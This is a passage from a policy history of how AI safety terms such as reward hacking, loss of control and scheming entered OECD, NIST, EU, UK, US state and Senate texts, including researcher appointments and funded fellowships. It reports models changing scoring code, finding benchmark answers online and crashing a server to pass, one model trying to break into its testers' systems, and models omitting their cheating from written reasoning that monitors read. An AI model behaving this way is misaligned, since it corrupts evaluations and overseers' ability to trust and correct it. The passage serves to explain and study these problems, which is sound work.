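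The OECD revised its recommendation on AI in May 2024, partly because of generative AI. The original principle on robustness had listed two ways to achieve it: keeping records so that people can trace what a system did, and managing risk systematically. The revision moved both to the principle on accountability and replaced them with a call for mechanisms to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". That phrase is the closest the OECD has come to mentioning reward hacking. It is broad enough to cover it, but it doesn't specify how to detect a system that behaves badly and scores well.

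NIST is also revising its framework. At the end of August 2026, it said that the new version was still in progress and that the Playbook would follow. The Berkeley question about perverse objectives would fit in the Playbook as easily now as in 2022. NIST covers attacks in much more detail, in a long taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that it updated in March 2025. Engineers can look up types of attack and known defences there, but for problems with their own reward function, NIST's guidance offers only the word "valid".

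## Researchers who moved into government, 2016 to 2026

The Berkeley researchers who wrote to NIST about its framework could only suggest wording for NIST's staff to accept or reject, whereas a researcher who takes a government post can draft the official text. In the October 2016 report that quoted the five problems from *Concrete Problems*, the White House recommended that researchers take such posts. In 2024 Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, took a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute.

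### The 2016 advice and its borrowed wording

In its chapter on regulation, the National Science and Technology Council argued that agencies need their own technical experts to regulate products such as self-driving cars. Recommendation 5 called for enough technical "seats at the table" when agencies discuss policy, and Recommendation 6 called on agencies to use every available way of exchanging staff. As an example, the Council described a programme under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 through which federal agencies exchange staff with universities and other bodies.

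The Council's description closely matches *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a web page from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. The two texts share 32 consecutive words about who may take part, and they remain similar after that passage.

| OPM | The Council, October 2016 |
|---|---|
| "if used strategically, can help agencies meet their needs" | "If used strategically, the IPA program can help agencies meet their needs" |
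| Hard-to-fill jobs "such as Information Technology and Nurses" | Hard-to-fill jobs, and "candidates from diverse technical backgrounds" |
| "both recruiters and ambassadors for positions in your agency" | "both recruiters and ambassadors for the Federal workforce" |
| Federal nurses who teach "can inspire students about Federal employment" | Agency staff who teach "can inspire students to consider Federal employment" |

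The Council's staff apparently took the passage from OPM without citing it. OPM's page is undated, so OPM could have copied the Council, but the page refers to data from the 2010 fiscal year, and a drafter is more likely to change nurses to "agency staff" than the reverse. The lack of a footnote elsewhere in the Council's report is therefore poor evidence that its staff wrote a passage themselves.

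### Who pays, who supervises and which rules apply

Under the IPA programme, the agency and the home organisation negotiate how to split the cost of an assignment. The agency may pay all, some or none of it, and OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay more. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency may extend it by another two. The researcher must have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days before the assignment. Afterwards, the researcher can return to the old job or a comparable one. OPM does not have to approve the assignment.

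An agency can appoint a visiting researcher, who becomes a federal employee for the length of the visit, or take the researcher on "detail", in which case he or she mostly remains an employee of the home organisation. Either kind of visitor may lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but may not rate or discipline federal staff. OPM lists no limits on drafting, so a visiting researcher could write most of a report that federal officials then approve.

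The conflict rules mostly deal with money and loyalty. Visitors may not take part in a matter in which their home organisation has a financial interest, act as anyone's agent in dealings with the government, or disclose confidential information. A professor barred from helping to award a contract to her own university could still write "distributional shift" where a civil servant would have written "changing conditions", because nobody makes money from that choice.

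The programme is open to governments, universities and nonprofit organisations, so a commercial AI laboratory cannot lend staff through it. The Defense Department has a separate exchange with companies, and the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) describes its stricter rules. Company staff must disclose their finances and may not see commercially valuable nonpublic information. They may not do "inherently governmental" work unless the secretary requests it, and their employer may not recover their salaries through federal contracts.

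In a funded fellowship, a donor pays and the host office supervises. The best-known one in AI policy is the Technology Policy Fellowship, which began at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fellowship offered training, mentorship and a fully funded placement of 6 or 12 months in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Good Ventures' grant record, *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022), puts the cost of that year's group at $2,869,940. The money went to the fellows, some of their hosts and other expenses.

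The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, now runs the fellowship. One of Horizon's founders, Remco Zwetsloot, wrote about structural risks from AI with Allan Dafoe in 2019. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the 1970 Act lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in agencies. OPM describes only assignments to federal agencies, so its account of the conflict rules does not show which ones apply to a fellow in a senator's office.

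### Jason Matheny's posts

Jason Matheny has moved between government and research several times. While directing IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, he co-chaired the task force that wrote the 2016 federal research plan. He then became founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. After serving on the National Security Commission on AI, he oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, then became head of RAND, a large think tank. Politico reported that he joined the trust that helps govern the AI company Anthropic in September 2023.

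Of Matheny's posts, the one on the task force provides the best evidence about wording, because he helped lead the group that wrote the plan. Yet the plan cites *Concrete Problems* without naming any of the paper's five problems. His role gave him the opportunity to introduce the terms, but that was not enough to get them into the text. Either he did not press for them or someone else left them out.

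CSET's wording also reached NIST through Berkeley's researchers, whose question about perverse objectives came from a CSET paper.

Politico found stronger evidence of authorship for Jeff Alstott, who had worked in the White House alongside Matheny before joining RAND. In April 2023, Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the proposal was not yet final.

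If one of those 40 people had pasted a paragraph into a bill, comparing the bill with published papers and comments would not have revealed the source. Two senators later proposed AI licences, but that doesn't show that any of them did this. The senators' staff could also have got the idea from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had publicly urged Congress to adopt it.

### Paul Christiano and the two institutes

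Paul Christiano is a more direct link between *Concrete Problems* and government. In 2023 the UK government created the Frontier AI Taskforce under the investor Ian Hogarth, and Christiano joined its advisory board with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. Geoffrey Irving, who had written *AI Safety via Debate* with Christiano and Dario Amodei, became the institute's research director in early 2024. In April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary named Christiano head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST.

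Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note at the top of its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a few months later.

Researchers who knew the vocabulary well therefore held senior posts in both countries. Showing that they chose the words in a particular document takes more evidence, and institute publications vary in how much they provide. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public analysis of two years of testing, includes a long list of contributors. The list shows who took part, but not who decided to use "robustness" in a given paragraph.

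The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the discussion paper *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* in October 2023, before an international summit at Bletchley Park. Officials thanked a panel of outside reviewers that included Christiano, Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts many predictions of catastrophe. Reviewers can object to a draft's terms, so they have more influence than someone who only attends a workshop, although the department still decided what to change.

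### Two ways to lose control

The department's officials described two ways people might lose control of AI. People might hand over more and more important decisions until they could not easily take them back, or AI systems might actively seek influence and reduce human control. The officials said experts disagreed about how likely this was.

These two routes call for different precautions. A city could let software run its traffic lights, then its buses and then its ambulances, until no employee remembers how to do the work by hand. The city would then have lost control even if the software did exactly what its designers intended. Keeping trained staff would help, but better reward functions would not. If the software instead learned to block the engineers who tried to change it, trained staff might not be enough.

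Governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned an international scientific review, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio chairs it, and the UK institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, and the second in February 2026 with more than 100. Unlike the drafters of the American research plans, the report's writers are named and had the final say over its content, although governments nominated members of the advisory panel.

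Both editions define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The traffic software would meet this definition only if the city could neither retrain its staff nor buy another system. The office robot that covers its camera does not meet it, because anyone can uncover the lens.

The 2025 report gave goal misspecification its own definition, in the technical sense, which makes clear that it may happen every day without leading to loss of control. The 2026 report warned that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests may fail to reveal dangerous capabilities. By then, staff at the American and British institutes were finding the same behaviour in their own records.

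### From reward hacking to "cheating"

On 28 November 2025, CAISI published several pages about AI models that cheat on tests. In the background page, NIST staff explained that developers who use reinforcement learning must stop models from settling on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward", a problem they called "reward hacking". The definition is accurate and uses the researchers' own term. The 2016 White House report had only quoted that term, and the 2023 research plan had used "specification gaming".

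For evidence, the staff relied on recent tests:

- METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had seen models change the scoring code or find the answer that the scorer used to check their work.
- Scale AI, a company, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Scores fell by about 15 per cent when it blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks.
- Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common tests that no model could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

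NIST's staff did not mention *Concrete Problems*. METR grew out of a research centre that Christiano had founded, so the term might have reached CAISI through his colleagues as well as his own appointment. But Hamin and Edelman signed the main page, and by 2025 anyone who tested AI models for a living would have known the term. Readers can tell from the signatures who wrote the page, but not who introduced the term to CAISI.

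Hamin and Edelman used "evaluation cheating" only for tests. They defined it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and its design, and "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". They divided it into "solution contamination", where a model finds information that gives away the answer, and "grader gaming", where a model scores highly "without fulfilling the 'spirit' of the intended task". OpenAI's Greg Brockman had also used the word "spirit" when he told Congress in 2018 about the boat race, but it is too natural a word for this idea to show that they borrowed it.

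One example of grader gaming comes from a test in which models must break into a server through a particular security flaw. Some models flooded the server with requests until it crashed, and the automatic grader counted that as a success. A buyer who read the scores would have thought these models could find and use subtle flaws, when they had only shown that they could overload a server.

In July 2026, UK AISI staff published their own findings in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which does not use the term "reward hacking". It defines cheating as an action, outside a task's scope or against its rules, that a model takes to reach a goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The three definitions only partly overlap.

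| What a model does | Reward hacking | Evaluation cheating (CAISI) | Cheating (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds an unintended shortcut in training and earns a high reward | Yes | No, because it is not a test | If the shortcut is out of scope or against the rules |
| Crashes the server in a test and passes | Yes, if the test score counts as its objective | Yes, grader gaming | If crashing it is out of scope or against the rules |
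| Finds the answer online and passes | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, solution contamination | If the search is out of scope or against the rules |
| Attacks the testers' own computers and fails the task | No, because the score is low | No, because it has not solved the task | Yes |

The last row affects the published numbers. On the server test, Hamin and Edelman found that at least 4.8 per cent of the logs contained a success due to cheating. On two other benchmarks, no recorded kind of cheating accounted for more than 0.3 per cent. The British staff counted attempts, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The tests were different, but the counting method alone could produce such a gap. A model that tried to cheat in 141 of 1,000 runs and succeeded in 48 would score 14.1 per cent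 by the British method and 4.8 per cent by the American one.

The evidence also conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. In the Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic tests, they generally did. The UK institute's staff found no clear trend and concluded that the methods used to train a model matter a great deal. Both results could be right. When a task has no honest solution, a capable model that keeps trying can only find dishonest ones, but on ordinary tasks greater ability also makes honest success more likely.

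The British staff accidentally made one of their own tasks impossible by setting it up wrongly. The model they were testing wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The written reward would have given no credit for this persistence, and the term "reward hacking" would not have covered it, but a safety institute clearly needs a word for this kind of behaviour.

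### What the plain word adds and loses

"Cheating" is easier for a minister to understand than "reward hacking", but unlike "accident" it suggests dishonesty. The UK AISI staff wrote that they used the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent", and NIST's staff explained that what matters for a measurement is whether the model violated the evaluator's intent. A newspaper headline about cheating models will probably leave out both qualifications, and readers may then blame the model alone when a badly written test is also at fault.

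The British findings also concern scalable oversight, although the staff use the phrase "growing oversight challenge" instead. They could not read every step of every run, so they had another AI model search the records for cheating and checked its results against examples people had identified. Asking the tested models was unreliable because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning was also unreliable because it often did not mention the cheating. The staff warned that these methods may work less well on more capable models.

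This is the problem Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, except that a monitoring program replaces the rare human inspection. The institute had hired Irving, so its staff certainly knew the problem's technical name. They probably left it out because their readers would not have known it. The idea appears here without the term, so a search for "scalable oversight" would miss it.

In at least some of CAISI's work, "robustness" still has the narrower meaning of resistance to attack. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists tests of the "robustness of frontier models to novel attacks", in which researchers try to turn an AI agent against its user. A model could pass all of these tests and still cause harm without being attacked, for example by crashing a server to get a higher score from its grader.

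### The dispute over funded fellows

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had funded the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

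Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought that fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers might gain. He saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president and had once roomed with Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*.

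Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was more concerned that attention to speculative dangers would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also expected licences to protect the few companies that could afford them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University added that Congress has little attention to spare for technology, so whoever chooses its first topic may be choosing the only one it addresses.

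Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on large companies but not on smaller ones, which do not build such models. That holds only for small companies that never train an advanced model. A start-up that wanted to challenge OpenAI would first need a licence under a licensing law. Levine and Raji were therefore mostly talking about different competitors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed licensing a few months earlier because it "looks like picking winners".

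Supporters and critics largely agreed that government lacked expertise. Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices should ideally have permanent experts so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Congressman Bill Foster had complained about the same shortage in 2018. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donations to Horizon, reported that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Supporters can take this as proof that the fellowship fills a gap, and critics as proof that a donor's choice of people has effects long after the funding ends.

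The dispute was partly over how much counts as disclosure. Fortune (2023), summarising the Politico report, said that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". But Politico had found many of the fellows' names and biographies on Horizon's website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, complained more narrowly that an intermediary hid the original donor. A senator could easily learn that an adviser came from Horizon without learning who had funded Horizon.

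Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied that they selected fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview. The document partly supports the denials, but it also shows that the donor's priorities at least appeared in the recruitment material.

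Politico had weaker evidence that fellows wrote official text than that they were present, and it did not trace any sentence in a bill to a fellow. Open Philanthropy's web page listed "drafting legislation" among their tasks. But the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had mostly worked on a law about semiconductors and research, Senator Todd Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity, and Blumenthal's office would not say what its fellow did. Other offices replied that senators made the decisions and senior staff supervised.

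### Research on industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied company influence more systematically in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 AI policy specialists and counted how many mentioned each way industry might steer American regulation.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
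| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These numbers reflect what 17 specialists, chosen for their expertise rather than at random, think happens. They do not measure how often it succeeds. Still, agenda-setting fits the history of these terms better than direct drafting does. A company can influence policy by persuading an agency to test for cheating, even if civil servants write the whole test.

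The interviewees worried most about regulation that was missing, weak or too focused on some goals at the expense of others. The first two concerns conflict with Politico's account of insiders who wanted strict licences, but the third is consistent with it. "Industry influence" can therefore mean pressure to regulate less or to regulate the wrong thing, and evidence of one does not establish the other.

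### Appointments at CAISI in 2026

By 2026, a connection with an AI laboratory could also end a government appointment. Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher who had published on how weak supervisors might train stronger models, became director of CAISI that spring. He left less than a week after taking office, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Burns had spent his career on scalable oversight and related problems, but he left too soon to bring any of that work into an official document.

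His successor, Chris Fall, came from government science rather than AI safety research. He had worked at the Office of Naval Research, the Department of Energy and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that officials had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary. That month, the White House left CAISI out of a new AI and cybersecurity initiative that included its parent department.

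Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director. The Commerce Department had not said when it would choose a permanent director, according to the Financial Express article *Who is Arvind Raman?*

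## Laws, codes and executive plans, 2021 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2026, terms from safety research appeared in an EU law and its accompanying code, a White House plan, two state laws and a Senate bill. These texts differ widely in legal force. Companies can legally ignore NIST's advice on robustness, but once a legislature makes robustness a duty, somebody has to decide who owes that duty and what would prove a breach.

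| Text | Status in October 2026 | Terms close to the research |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Robustness, feedback loops, data poisoning, adversarial examples |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary, final since July 2025 | Loss of control, misalignment |
| US AI Action Plan | Executive policy, with no duties for companies | Interpretability, control, robustness |
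| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Loss of control, deceptive techniques |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Incidents involving a model's own conduct |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Only proposed | Loss-of-control scenario, scheming behavior |

### Robustness in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits. The adopted text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their working life.

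Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and puts resistance to attackers under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares these legal terms with machine learning research, where "robustness" covers both. NIST's 2023 framework divides the subject in much the same way as the EU. An engineer who followed the narrower meaning of "robustness" added to the US research plan in 2019 might work only on what the EU calls cybersecurity.

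The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) set out the Act's basic structure, but legislators changed several duties before adopting it.

| Subject | 2021 proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Systems must be resilient | Systems must be "as resilient as possible" |
| Feedback loops | Developers must address them | Developers must also eliminate or reduce the risk as far as possible |
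| Attacks | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | Adds model poisoning and confidentiality attacks |
| Response to attacks | Prevent and control them | Also detect, respond to and resolve them |
| Measurement | No provision | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods |

The adopted wording, "as resilient as possible", removes an absolute duty that no developer could have met, since every system fails under some conditions. It is therefore less of a concession to industry than it looks. Under it, a regulator can ask the more practical question of whether the developer could reasonably have done more.

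A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose a benefits agency makes 100 inspections a year across two districts, and 10 per cent of claims in each are fraudulent. It starts with 60 inspections in the north and 40 in the south, so it finds six fraudulent claims in the north and four in the south. A model that learns only from these totals will treat fraud as more common in the north. If the agency then moves ten inspections a year to the district where it found more fraud, the split becomes 70 to 30, then 80 to 20, and each year's results appear to justify the previous move.

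Feedback loops can cause distributional shift because the system itself changes the mix of cases. Article 15's duty on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn after sale. A model that has stopped learning can still meet new kinds of cases, and then only the general requirements on errors and consistent performance apply. If a high-risk system scored 95 per cent in tests but 84.5 per cent in use because the cases had changed, a regulator could argue that it did not perform consistently. Its developer could reply that the declared accuracy referred to familiar cases. Article 15 does not require the system to recognise unfamiliar cases, which was one of the two things Amodei and colleagues wanted.

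Reward hacking fits the article less well. A hospital system rewarded for keeping its waiting list short, for example, might learn to remove patients who miss one telephone call. No component would have failed, nobody would have attacked the system, and it would perform well by the measure its designer chose. A developer might catch the problem by following the Act's separate rules on risk management and human oversight, but could miss it by checking only robustness.

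Regulators will be able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the high-risk rules. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable in July. The European Union's *Article 15* page now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Nobody has yet had to defend an interpretation of "robustness" in an enforcement case.

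### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and extra duties for those that pose "systemic" risks. These duties began in August 2025, a month after the Commission published a code to help companies meet them. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signing the code is voluntary, but regulators may look more closely at companies that refuse and expect them to prove compliance in other ways.

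Unlike most of the American plans, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names its drafters on the cover. It lists three chairs and six vice-chairs for the safety and security chapter. One vice-chair, Daniel Privitera, was also lead writer of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, under Bengio. People who knew the research vocabulary therefore led the drafting and did not have to persuade a civil servant to adopt it.

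According to CSET, every company covered by the chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is broader than the International AI Safety Report's, which also requires that people have no clear way to regain control.

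Companies must also examine a model's "propensities", meaning what it tends to do, as well as what it is capable of doing. Propensities can include the faults described in *Concrete Problems*. For example, a robot that is able to cover its cameras is reward hacking only if it does so. The drafters list misalignment with human intent as a propensity. They may have taken this phrase from safety research or from the Act itself, whose introductory recitals mention "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". We can't tell which from the chairs' expertise, because anyone drafting a code under the Act would have read the recitals.

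The Code went through three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The first draft listed six main risks, including loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, and large-scale discrimination. The final version treats automated AI research as one possible source of loss of control, and no longer requires every company to assess the risk of discrimination.

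AI companies had opportunities to influence these changes. In their introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs wrote that they had revised the second draft after feedback and would take more through a survey, working groups and workshops for model providers. But academics, campaigners and governments also commented, and the chairs did not say whose comments led to which edits. A company's comment asking for one of these changes in the same words would be stronger evidence of influence than its participation in a workshop.

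### Robustness and control in the White House plan

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for federal agencies to carry out. One of its headings calls for breakthroughs in "interpretability, control, and robustness". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. According to the plan, these breakthroughs are needed because developers often cannot tell why a model gave a particular answer, which makes models hard to predict and risky to use in defence or where lives are at stake.

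The word "robustness" in the heading could include robustness to changing conditions, but the research programme beneath it, which DARPA was to lead, covers only "adversarial robustness". The text added to the research plan in 2019 was limited in the same way.

"Control" is harder to interpret. Since 2023, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, had used "AI control" to mean methods for preventing harm from a model even if it tries to defeat its safeguards. The DARPA programme covers "AI control systems", which could mean Redwood's methods or almost any mechanism that lets a person direct a machine. The word was just as ambiguous in OSTP's 2016 request for comments.

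A plan can leave such words undefined because it requires nothing of companies. The White House later set up a review of advanced models before release under Executive Order 14409. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) describes this review as voluntary. Yet the government suspended two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, according to a letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published. The letter's signatories complained of a "black-box" process. If officials can stop a release without publishing a definition of the risk, developers have to guess what they mean.

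### State laws that require an injury

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage risk, and all developers it covers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

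Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes legislators' concern about "malicious uses and malfunctions", including loss of control. These two terms resemble the categories in the International AI Safety Report. They probably reached the law through an expert working group that drew on the report and whose recommendations the law partly adopts. Fei-Fei Li, a witness at the 2018 House hearing, was one of the group's leaders. A bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025) names three outside sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Sponsors of California bills often supply draft wording, so they could also have contributed the terms.

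In a California State Senate release, Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, gave "loss of model control" as an example of an incident that companies would have to report. The enacted law is narrower. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes it as covering loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". This clause would apply to a model that ignored one command and burned a worker's hand, but not to one that ignored every command for a week without hurting anyone. Since the law does not define "loss of control", the injury is easier to prove.

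Another clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the clause makes an exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without that exception, a company that tested its models carefully for deception would have more to report than one that did not test for it. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

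The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required companies to report a model that acted on its own without a user's request, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. But New York requires a report within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

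### One definition, clause by clause

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a much longer definition. Under U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Department of Energy would test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and collect data on how likely they are to cause "adverse AI incidents". One kind of incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines in seven alternative clauses. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still under deliberation.

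| Clause: the system... | Nearest research concept | Evidence that would show it | Ordinary fault it would also catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) behaves contrary to its instruction or programming | Reward hacking, in some cases | The instruction or code, and a log of actions | A chatbot writes 120 words when asked for 100 |
| (B) deviates from rules that people set | Safe exploration, if the rule forbids dangerous trials | The written rule and a log | A spam filter lets through a blocked address |
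| (C) alters rules or safety constraints without authorisation | Resistance to correction | Settings before and after, and a list of permissions | A photo program resets its privacy settings during an update |
| (D) operates beyond its intended scope | Distributional shift, loosely | A statement of scope and a record of use | A hospital uses a scan reader for adults on children |
| (E) pursues goals other than those intended | Goal misspecification and reward hacking | Tests in which the intended and actual goals lead to different actions | A route planner finds the shortest road when its designer meant the fastest |
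| (F) subverts oversight or shutdown | Resistance to correction | False records, or a blocked stop command | A program freezes and ignores the stop button, if "subverts" needs no intent |
| (G) otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | Emergent behaviour | Predictions made in advance, and proof of very wide harm | Few, because the harm must be so great |

The clauses are joined by "or", so meeting any one is enough, and only the last, clause G, mentions harm. A court might decide that "otherwise" in clause G also limits the first six to harmful behaviour, but the plain wording does not require that. The definition covers any AI model, program or tool, although the department would test only the largest systems. By this definition, the overlong chatbot answer is a loss-of-control scenario, even if the user asks for a shorter one and gets it.

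Clause A does not clearly cover reward hacking. A robot that covers its camera is following its programming but not the instruction to clean the office, so whether the clause applies depends on whether an inspector judges the robot by its code or by the instruction. Clause E avoids this difficulty because it compares the system's goal with the intended one. An inspector could prove a breach of clause E by counting the messes in the room and comparing the total with the robot's own score.

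The definition is broad, but it does not cover negative side effects. A robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room is doing its assigned task, in the intended place and for the intended purpose. Unless someone had made a rule about vases, only clause G could apply, and a broken vase does not harm humanity. The definition also does not cover the gradual handover of decisions that British officials described in 2023, because every system involved might behave as intended.

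The breadth would also make the department's data hard to use. Suppose two models each disobey a trivial instruction in one task out of 100. The first also disables its monitoring in one task out of 100,000, the second in one out of 1,000. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one loss-of-control scenario is at least

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996 per cent

for both models. The chance that a model disables its monitoring at least once is about 1 per cent for the first and 63 per cent for the second. A single figure for loss of control would hide the difference that Congress most needs to know about. The department could solve this by reporting each clause separately, which the bill would allow.

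A company would owe at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in the programme or for releasing a system while refusing, but the bill sets no penalty for a loss-of-control scenario itself. A broad definition is less dangerous in a law that collects data than in one that bases fines on that definition. But the department would also have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, and a later law could easily reuse the definition and attach penalties to it.

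The bill defines "scheming behavior" separately, as behaviour to deceive designers or operators, including by "hiding its true capabilities and objectives". The likely source is *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a December 2024 paper by Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Its abstract describes scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals, "hiding their true capabilities and objectives". The two phrases differ only in the pronoun, which is strong evidence of borrowing without citation, although the drafters could have found the phrase in a news report or in a submission to their offices.

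The bill's definition of "scheming" leaves out misaligned goals. Under the bill, a model that overstates how thoroughly it has checked its work could be scheming if the overstatement counts as behaviour to deceive. Meinke and colleagues would also require that the model be hiding its pursuit of a goal of its own. A goal is harder to prove than a false statement, so the omission makes the clause easier to apply, but it also makes a finding of "scheming" less alarming than the word suggests.

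### What officials called the Hugging Face incident

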